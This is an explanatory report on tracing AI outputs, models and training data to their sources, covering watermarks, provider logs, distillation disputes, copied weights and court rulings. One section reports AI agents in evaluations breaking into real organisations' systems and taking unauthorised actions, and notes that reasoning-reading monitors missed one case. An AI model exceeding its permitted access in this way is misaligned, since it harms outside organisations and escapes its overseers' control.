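Signed metadata is also less reliable when the signing program runs on a user's own computer. The program needs the private key to sign a file, so a skilled user may be able to copy the key and sign anything with it. A Content Credential made on a company's server is therefore better evidence of origin than one made on a suspect's laptop, even if both signatures are mathematically valid. The Code makes an exception to its key-security requirement for signing on a user's computer.

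The Code also allows providers to offer forensic detection, which relies on natural traces when no mark remains. It does not require this, because its drafters did not consider the technique mature enough.

### From an output to an account

A mark rarily identifies the user, so tracing an output to a person usually relies on the provider's logs. If police have a fraudulent letter with Claude's watermark, they can ask Anthropic to search its stored outputs for the same text. A match could identify the account that generated the letter, if Anthropic still has the records.

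An exact search fails if the sender changed a few words. A provider can allow for this by storing a compact description of each output that stays similar after small edits. The European Commission's Code calls this fingerprinting, though it is unrelated to model fingerprints.

The Code permits logging and fingerprinting but does not require them or accept them as a substitute for marking. A signatory that uses them must log only outputs, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs when they have served their purpose. The Code expressly creates no general duty to keep prompts. A log of outputs could confirm that a system wrote the letter without revealing who requested it. The provider would need other records, such as billing or security records, to find the account.

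These limits protect people who have done nothing wrong. A complete log of a chatbot's answers would contain medical advice, business plans and journalists' conversations about their sources, and a thief or a government could obtain all of it at once. Storing ordinary hashes instead of readable text reduces that risk, but only lets investigators search for exact copies. A fingerprint that still matches after the text is edited is more useful, but it may also reveal more about the original text.

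Short retention has a drawback too. According to the complaint in the Tennessee case, the earliest images dated from late July 2025, and the girl learned of them in December. A provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the earliest records before she knew about the images. If the provider had kept logs for six months, police could still have obtained those records by requesting them at the time of the arrest.

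China's rules let a provider give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log with information about that user for at least six months, which preserves a link to a person when the public gets less warning that the content is AI-generated.

An output that reaches the user through an intermediary can be hard to trace even when every company keeps good logs. If a customer used an app built on Claude, Anthropic's records may identify only the app's operator, because the request came from the operator's account. The operator's records identify the customer but may not include the full output. Investigators would then need to get both companies' logs before either company deletes its own, and they would need a way to match the entries, such as a shared request number or the exact time.

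## Incidents in which a model or its source had to be identified

In most well-documented incidents, investigators identified the source mainly from company records rather than by analyzing the output. Identification therefore depended on who held the records, whether they checked them, and whether they disclosed what they found.

### A cloned voice and a telephone trail

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID falsely showed a number belonging to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

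The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) explains how the state found the source of the robocalls. The state's election lawyers asked the Industry Traceback Group to trace specific calls. In a traceback, each phone company looks up which company handed it the call, until the search reaches the customer who placed it. This search led through Lingo Telecom to another Texas company, Life Corporation, and a man named Walter Monk. The attorney general announced the result 16 days after the calls and sent both companies subpoenas and notices to preserve their records.

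By then, the press had reported that analysts had identified ElevenLabs as the likely voice generator. The attorney general's office said it could not confirm those reports. It had found the sender without knowing which model made the voice.

The traceback identified the company that transmitted the calls, but Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind them. The person who made the recording helped to expose him. JURIST's *New Hampshire AI robocall imitating President Joe Biden traced to Dean Phillips* quotes an account in which this person believed the recording was a trial, then woke three days later to a text message that read "shhhhh". Kramer admitted his role when confronted with evidence, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project.

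In its headline, JURIST traced the call beyond Kramer to the presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, for whom Kramer had done some work. Kramer said he acted alone (Fortune, 2024). Neither phone records nor analysis of the voice could establish whether he did.

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) reports that a grand jury indicted Kramer on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He also received a $6 million federal fine, and the League of Women Voters sued him and both companies. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. He had admitted arranging the calls, and the only dispute by then was whether he had committed a crime.

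### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs as it goes.) According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. But they could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download. Commands, like code, probably carry few natural traces of the model that wrote them.

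Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach during an internal test. The admission is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to a break-in. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the two companies described different routes into the system. Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Both may be partly right, since an attack can use several routes.

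OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents spread over six runs. Claude's task in each test was to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network that was meant to have no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and Claude attacked real organisations.

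The transcript of each run tied these acts to Claude. It recorded the model's commands, the replies to them and the reasoning the model wrote. Anthropic knew which model it had started in each run, so it could name the exact versions: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Detectors that work from text alone can almost never identify the exact version of a new model. The victims could not have helped much, as Anthropic reached two of the three organisations and neither had noticed the intrusion.

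The first search also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. The search had overlooked a whole set of runs with internet access. Staff found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

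Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Readers can judge from the published transcript what Mythos 5 did in that run, but they cannot tell whether the search missed other runs.

Identifying the model did not explain its behaviour. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It later restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their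 beliefs.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to help select targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

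His answer is not evidence either way. An investigator would need to know whether Maven sent Claude any request about the site, what Claude returned, and what officers did with it. If such records exist, the public has not seen them, and Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but outsiders cannot check this. They also cannot use watermarks or style detectors, because they have no output to test.

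Even a complete log might not show who was responsible. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI. If Claude had repeated an error from an old database, the log would show its answer, but investigators would still have to determine whether officers would have chosen the same target without that answer.

### Accounts and traffic as evidence of distillation

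Accusing a company of distillation means claiming both that it collected another model's answers and that it trained its own model on them. Most of the published evidence concerns the collection.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the requests came through resellers. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

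Some of these links are more persuasive than others. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it matched the timing of the traffic to the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, but any keen customer might switch that fast. Anthropic published an approximation of a typical prompt, but not the addresses or metadata others would need to check the attribution.

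In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. In a letter to US senators, it blamed the company's Qwen lab for nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the total to seven labs and gave counts for five of them.

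| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
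| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning and cleaned it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company to collect them.

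These figures are not counts of training examples, because Zhipu used Claude partly to tidy transcripts it already had and Alibaba used it for engineering work. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account cannot always be traced to a single lab.

Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, Claude may have written some of the answers that customers saved as Kimi's. Anyone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service therefore has to rule out substitution first, for example by comparing the answers with those generated from Kimi's published weights.

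### What the US government added

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also alleges that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

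The advisory names the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot supposedly copied, but its account of the two companies does not explain how the agencies know this. The agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's logs. If so, their agreement with Anthropic is not independent confirmation.

The advisory's account of DeepSeek's distillation conflicts with public release dates. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have helped to train R1, which the agencies date to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so its presence is not evidence of anything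 illicit.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study by the American think tank SCSP, is sympathetic to the accusation but treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also cautions that a reseller's involvement does not prove that every customer was distilling, and that benchmark scores cannot separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation.

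### Evidence in the accused models

Showing that Claude's answers shaped a rival model requires examining that model. Anthropic's September report describes pipelines for turning Claude's reasoning into training data, but includes no tests of the models trained on that data.

For Moonshot and Zhipu, there is some evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's logs. Detectors mistook texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's and noted Claude's habits in them, so the two kinds of evidence support each other. Alibaba is accused of by far the largest campaign, yet the same detectors mostly attributed texts from Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. This does not clear Alibaba, since a model could learn to reason or program from Claude without picking up its prose style, and Anthropic's claim concerns earlier versions of Qwen.

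Officials went beyond the public evidence in the dispute over Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying in July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3. The September advisory repeated the claim. In its report that month, Anthropic said Moonshot had sent most of the relayed requests to Opus, an older line of models, and described only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu.

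A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, leaving 15 days to train a new model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless and complained that officials had not justified it. Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before K3 launched, and a company can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than building a model from scratch. The timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Fable could still have improved it, and older Claude models could have contributed more.

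Other replies did not address the evidence in detail. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. China's government rejected the claims against Moonshot and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Alibaba did not reply to Chen and Zhang (2026), who wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Both points could be true even if all of Anthropic's counts were right.

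The accused companies could produce better evidence than anyone else. Moonshot could show K3's training data to an independent examiner, or train a smaller model with and without the disputed transcripts. Anthropic could show the same examiner the metadata.

### Leaked and copied weights

Disputes over copied weights are easier for outsiders to investigate, because the suspect model is often public. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model whose weights Mistral, a French company, had not released, though distillation could also have produced the resemblance. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the matter within days by saying that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. He said the leaked copy was watermarked, but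 not whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

A few months later, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V as their own model for interpreting images. Users found that its code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers then tested both models on ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips, using data they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The Stanford students apologised and withdrew the model.

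The characters worked as a fingerprint, although nobody had planted them for that purpose. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence that two models are related. Unrelated models may both read a character correctly because both are good, but they have little reason to misread it in the same way.

A dispute in July 2025 had no such resolution. An anonymous author using the name HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, the two main pieces of evidence were a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" and a correlation of 0.927 between the models' attention weights.

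The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's public code, but a company can reuse code without copying any weights. The correlation of 0.927 is also weaker evidence than it looks. HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of both models, then correlated the two sets of measurements. If the spread tends to grow with depth in most models, unrelated models will correlate strongly. For example, spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 over four layers of one model and 10, 12, 15 and 16 over four layers of another have a correlation of 0.98, although they share only an upward trend. To interpret 0.927, an examiner has to know how often independently trained models score that high.

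The day after HonestAGI posted its claim that a Pangu model was copied from Alibaba's Qwen, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied it. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had trained it on Huawei's own chips. Training on those chips would not rule out starting from Qwen's weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

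Whether Huawei's model was derived from Qwen remains unsettled despite the denial and the deletion. An examiner could compare the two models again using methods that have been tried on many pairs of unrelated models, and could ask Huawei for its training logs and early checkpoints. If Huawei started from random weights, its first checkpoints should not resemble Qwen.

### Failures that nobody reports

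Every case in this section became public because someone noticed a problem and reported it, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often attribution fails. Undetected intrusions go unreported, as do copied models that no one compares with the original. A false accusation may also go unrecognised, because an innocent company would issue much the same denial as a guilty one.

Anthropic's searches provide rare evidence about the missing cases. The January intrusion went unreported for about eight months. The larger scan then found all four known incidents, but that is too few to show that it rarely misses one. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, which made finding them an easy test. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos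 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Claude's review of the flagged transcripts could have had the same weakness.

Measuring the failure rate would require cases with known answers. A company could hide realistic break-ins among its transcripts and count how many its searchers find. It could also hire several outside groups to send distillation-like traffic through resellers, then check how often its investigators name the right group, name the wrong one, or accuse an ordinary customer.

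## What courts, liability law and royalty schemes accept as proof

In the main copyright rulings on generative AI, courts have relied on admissions, company records and outputs that the claimants generated. None of the rulings below depended on a model fingerprint or an influence score. Where outputs were in dispute, the claimants had usually typed the prompts themselves, so they knew which model had produced them. They also did not have to prove that an output would have been different without their work, because infringement depends on whether someone copied the work.

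| Case | How the court knew about the training data | Evidence from outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, San Francisco, June 2025 | Company records disclosed in the lawsuit | None; the authors did not allege infringing outputs | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books was not; later settled for $1.5 billion |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Stability admitted using some of the images | Pictures bearing Getty's or iStock's logo | Copyright claim failed; narrow trade mark win; Getty has permission to appeal |
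| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI did not dispute it | Song lyrics obtained with short questions | OpenAI infringed; it has appealed |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Suno did not dispute it | Songs regenerated from their lyrics | Suno infringed |

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Munich's regional court decided the case in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, then for the chorus and verses. ChatGPT did not search the web during these tests, so it could not have copied the lyrics from a page it had just read.

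The court relied on four facts: OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, the outputs were clearly recognisable as the songs, the questions were too simple to have supplied the words, and the lyrics were too long and complex to appear by chance. OpenAI replied that users can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a 13-part riddle whose answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it showed how much a user has to steer the model when it is not supplying the text from memory.

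The judges held that a memorised lyric is a copy, even though it is spread across the model's parameters and nobody can locate it. An MP3 file also stores music in altered form, and making one still counts as copying.

Popular lyrics appear on many websites, but the songwriter's right covers the song wherever it appears, so GEMA did not have to identify which page the model learned the lyrics from.

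For cases where the training data are unknown, LG München I also mentioned measuring how certain the model is of its output. GEMA did not need this method. A claimant who relied on certainty alone would face the same objection as membership inference, that nobody knows how certain the model would have been without training on the work.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case was still under appeal when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) in August.

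GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno did not dispute using the six works in training. According to LG München I (2026), Suno had taken them from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading.

GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and style into Suno, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, and GEMA said it had picked the one that showed the infringement most clearly.

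Picking the best of many attempts makes a chance resemblance more likely. If one recording in 1,000 resembled "Atemlos" by luck, 352 recordings would include at least one match about 30% of the time. At that rate, the chance for the eight recordings of "Mambo No. 5" would be under 1%. A defendant could fairly ask to hear the recordings that GEMA left out. But a long, distinctive melody should match by luck far less often than once in 1,000 recordings. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also reports that simple prompts repeatedly produced identical or very similar music. The judges did their own musical analysis as well, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*.

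### What Getty could not show

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had strong evidence that Stability AI used its pictures. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Stability admitted one dataset held about 12.3 million images from Getty's collections. But Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its claim over training. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

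The remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge rejected the claim because the model does not store the photographs.

Getty did better with its trade marks, because some generated pictures carried a distorted version of its visible logo or that of its subsidiary iStock. The logo was an accidental trace of the training data, much like the bamboo-strip characters that exposed Llama3-V. Even so, the judge based her findings on a few example images and could not tell how many more such images users had made. Getty had no evidence of how the number of logos in the training data affected the number in the outputs. Researchers could have measured that effect by training models on different shares of marked pictures. This is the only point in these cases where an experiment on training data might have filled a gap in the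 evidence.

She also declined to decide how many of Getty's works Stability had used. Filters may have removed some images before training, and Getty would have had to prove its rights in each work. An entry in a dataset's index therefore does not by itself prove that a model was trained on that work, even when the developer admits using the dataset.

Identifying the model also left open who was responsible for it. A university research group had published the first versions of Stable Diffusion on its own pages. The judge held that Stability was not directly liable for those releases, and was liable for those versions only when people accessed them through Stability's own services.

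Popple and Acton (2026) report that the judge has allowed Getty to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the London one. The courts differ on whether a model can be a copy, but they also had different evidence. GEMA submitted recognisable songs as evidence, whereas Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs.

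### Copying when no single work made the difference

Dai and Gifford found that deleting any one source usually changes a generated image very little, and there are competing legal readings of that result. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying.

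*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual copyright test in American courts as having two parts, access to the work and similarity to it. Training records can establish access, and comparing the output with the work can establish similarity. The Munich court reasoned in much the same way. This approach works well when a model recites a lyric but poorly when the resemblance is faint, because similarity alone then cannot rule out coincidence.

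Gifford thinks the result raises questions about whether outputs are derivative of anyone's work. But he adds that companies would have to change their models to use it, since the guarantee comes from his and Dai's special design. The developer of an ordinary image generator therefore can't simply cite the study as a defence.

Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a more practical defence would be for a company to remove a disputed picture from the training data and show that the output stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still produce something like it, having learned from parodies and other pictures that partly show the painting. This argument is risky in Europe, where the right to control copying covers indirect as well as direct reproduction.

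On the contrary view, artists' work matters collectively even when no single work does. Dai accepts that the model would not exist if every artist withdrew their work. Yavuz adds that a company may be liable for how it trained a model even if nobody can trace a particular output. The orders against Suno also distinguish training from outputs, with separate bans on copying the songs for training, storing them in the model, offering the model in Germany and producing the outputs. In Munich, at least, a claimant who can prove only that the songs were copied for training still has a case.

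### Presumptions in place of tracing

Someone injured by an AI product may have no access to the model, its logs or its training data. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive therefore shifts some of the burden of proof to the company. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must bring their laws into line by the same date. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products.

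The claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make both easier to prove:

1. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
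2. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
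4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that the claimant shows them to be likely.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends ten times the correct dose, and the user is hospitalized with dangerously low blood sugar. A technical explanation of the error might require finding the training examples behind it, which no current method can do reliably for a large commercial model. Under the directive, the user could rely on a screenshot and the hospital's records. If the court treats the recommendation as an obvious malfunction, it presumes a defect. An insulin overdose typically causes low blood sugar, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. The company could defend itself with a log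 showing that the app had recommended the correct dose.

A company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If it never kept the log, it might therefore avoid the presumption for withholding evidence, but it would also have nothing to rebut the other presumptions with.

Under the directive, the user can also sue without knowing which model the app used, because the app's maker is liable for a defective app even if the fault lies in another company's model. If the user can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month can be liable instead.

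These rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data files. They don't cover copyright infringement, and they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have created similar presumptions for fault-based claims.

A presumption decides who loses when the cause of a harm remains unknown, so a company will sometimes be held liable for harm its product did not cause. Lawmakers can justify that risk because the company is better placed to keep records and buy insurance. The same reasoning would not justify convicting a person on a presumed match.

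### Getting a match past an American judge

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party presenting an expert's technical match in US federal court to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that help a judge assess a method: whether it can be tested, whether experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

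Image classifiers do fairly well on the first questions, because their developers have published tests and error rates. They are more open to challenge on application, where an expert would usually have to repeat the tests on images like the disputed one.

If one side uses a language model to identify the source of a text, the other side can't repeat the analysis once the company withdraws or changes the model. Influence scores are even harder to defend, because experts can rarely check them on the model in dispute and published methods often disagree. A judge may still admit such evidence and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination, because the *Daubert* questions are only a guide. Some state courts instead consider mainly whether the relevant experts accept the method, which is hard to show when a technique's developers still disagree about what it measures.

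A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting a program's printout without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require such machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. A party submitting a report that a picture is "98% likely to be from Grok" would then need to show how the program works and how often it is wrong. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

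### Dividing money by influence

Payments can be based on much simpler evidence than a work's measured influence on a model. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was worth about $3,000 for each book on an agreed list, regardless of how much the book affected Claude. Its administrators needed to know only which books Anthropic had downloaded and who owned the rights.

Deng and colleagues propose a finer division for AI-generated music. A platform would put income from subscriptions, advertising and licences into a pool, then pay rights holders according to how much their recordings influenced each generated song and how often people played it. In a simple version, the payment to rights holder *j* is:

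$$\text{payment}_j=R\sum_m\frac{c_m}{C}\cdot\frac{s_{jm}}{\sum_k s_{km}}$$

Here *R* is the pool, *c<sub>m</sub>* the number of plays of generated song *m*, *C* the total number of plays, and *s<sub>jm</sub>* the influence of *j*'s catalogue on that song, with negative scores counted as zero.

Suppose a $1,000 royalty pool is split by plays between two generated songs, one with 900 plays and one with 100. If catalogue A accounts for 20% of the influence on the first and 90% on the second, A receives $180 plus $90, or $270. Catalogue B receives the other $730.

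The proposal defines influence as the leave-one-out effect on the probability of the generated music. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over notes and other musical events, so the influence on a passage is the sum of the influences on its events. A platform could therefore calculate payment for a ten-second clip as well as a whole song. The definition also brings back the problem of duplicates.

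Deng and colleagues tested the idea on two models that write musical notation, one trained on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and the other fine-tuned on 28,000 excerpts from pop songs. They report that fast gradient methods agreed reasonably well with retraining. Musical similarity identified the most influential pieces but otherwise matched influence poorly, so a scheme based on similarity would pay the obvious sources but allocate royalties poorly among the rest. The result may not apply to services such as Suno, which mainly generate sound instead of notation and train on millions of recordings.

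Calculating influence for every output could also cost more than the output earns. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce that cost for images. The method first uses gradients to estimate how much removing a training image would change the way the model cleans up noisy versions of the generated picture. It then trains a small network to reproduce the resulting rankings from the model's internal activity. Attribution with this network takes milliseconds, less time than generating the picture, and keeps most of the slower method's accuracy in retraining tests. But the rankings don't show how much more one contributor should be paid than another. The underlying score also ignores whether a training image made the picture more or less likely, so both kinds of image could earn the same amount.

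### Errors in payment and errors in blame

YouTube's Content ID already uses automated matching to divide money, though for ordinary videos rather than AI training. A rights holder supplies a recording, the system searches uploaded videos for it, and the rights holder can claim the revenue from any match. According to Deng and colleagues, most rights holders prefer claiming the revenue to having the video taken down. People have long criticised the system's false matches, but it remains the industry standard. Its task is easier than influence scoring because the music it searches for is in the video itself.

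A royalty scheme can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a trial. In the example above, if the method put A's influence on the popular song at 25% instead of 20%, A would receive $45 too much and B $45 too little. The platform could correct that in the next payment. Random errors also tend to cancel out. If each score is off by 20 percentage points, and the errors are independent and unbiased, a catalogue's average share over 10,000 equally popular songs would be off by only about 0.2 points.

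Systematic errors don't cancel out. A method that consistently undervalues folk music would underpay folk musicians every month, and suppliers who learn how to inflate their scores would gain at everyone else's expense. So even a royalty scheme that can work with noisy scores needs audits and a way to appeal.

Errors in assigning blame do not average out across cases. A developer wrongly held liable for one abusive image is still harmed, even if the tracing method is right about the next 10,000. Courts can reverse a judgment, but by then the accused may have lost customers, money or, in a criminal case, their liberty.

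Giving credit requires less proof than a lawsuit or a royalty scheme. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) argues that useful attribution is possible even when it is difficult to trace an output to individual training items. A developer can name the datasets or websites it used. A chatbot that looks up a news article can link to it, so readers can check the claim and visit the publisher's site. Such credit may sometimes be worth more to creators than payment.

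Creative Commons acknowledges that a list of millions of web addresses would mean little to most readers, and that one web page may hold work by several people whom the developer can't identify. A link to a retrieved article also leaves out what the model learned in training. Creative Commons therefore looks to technology, policy and social norms, such as the scholarly custom of citing sources without a court order. It warns that impractical requirements could discourage legitimate reuse.
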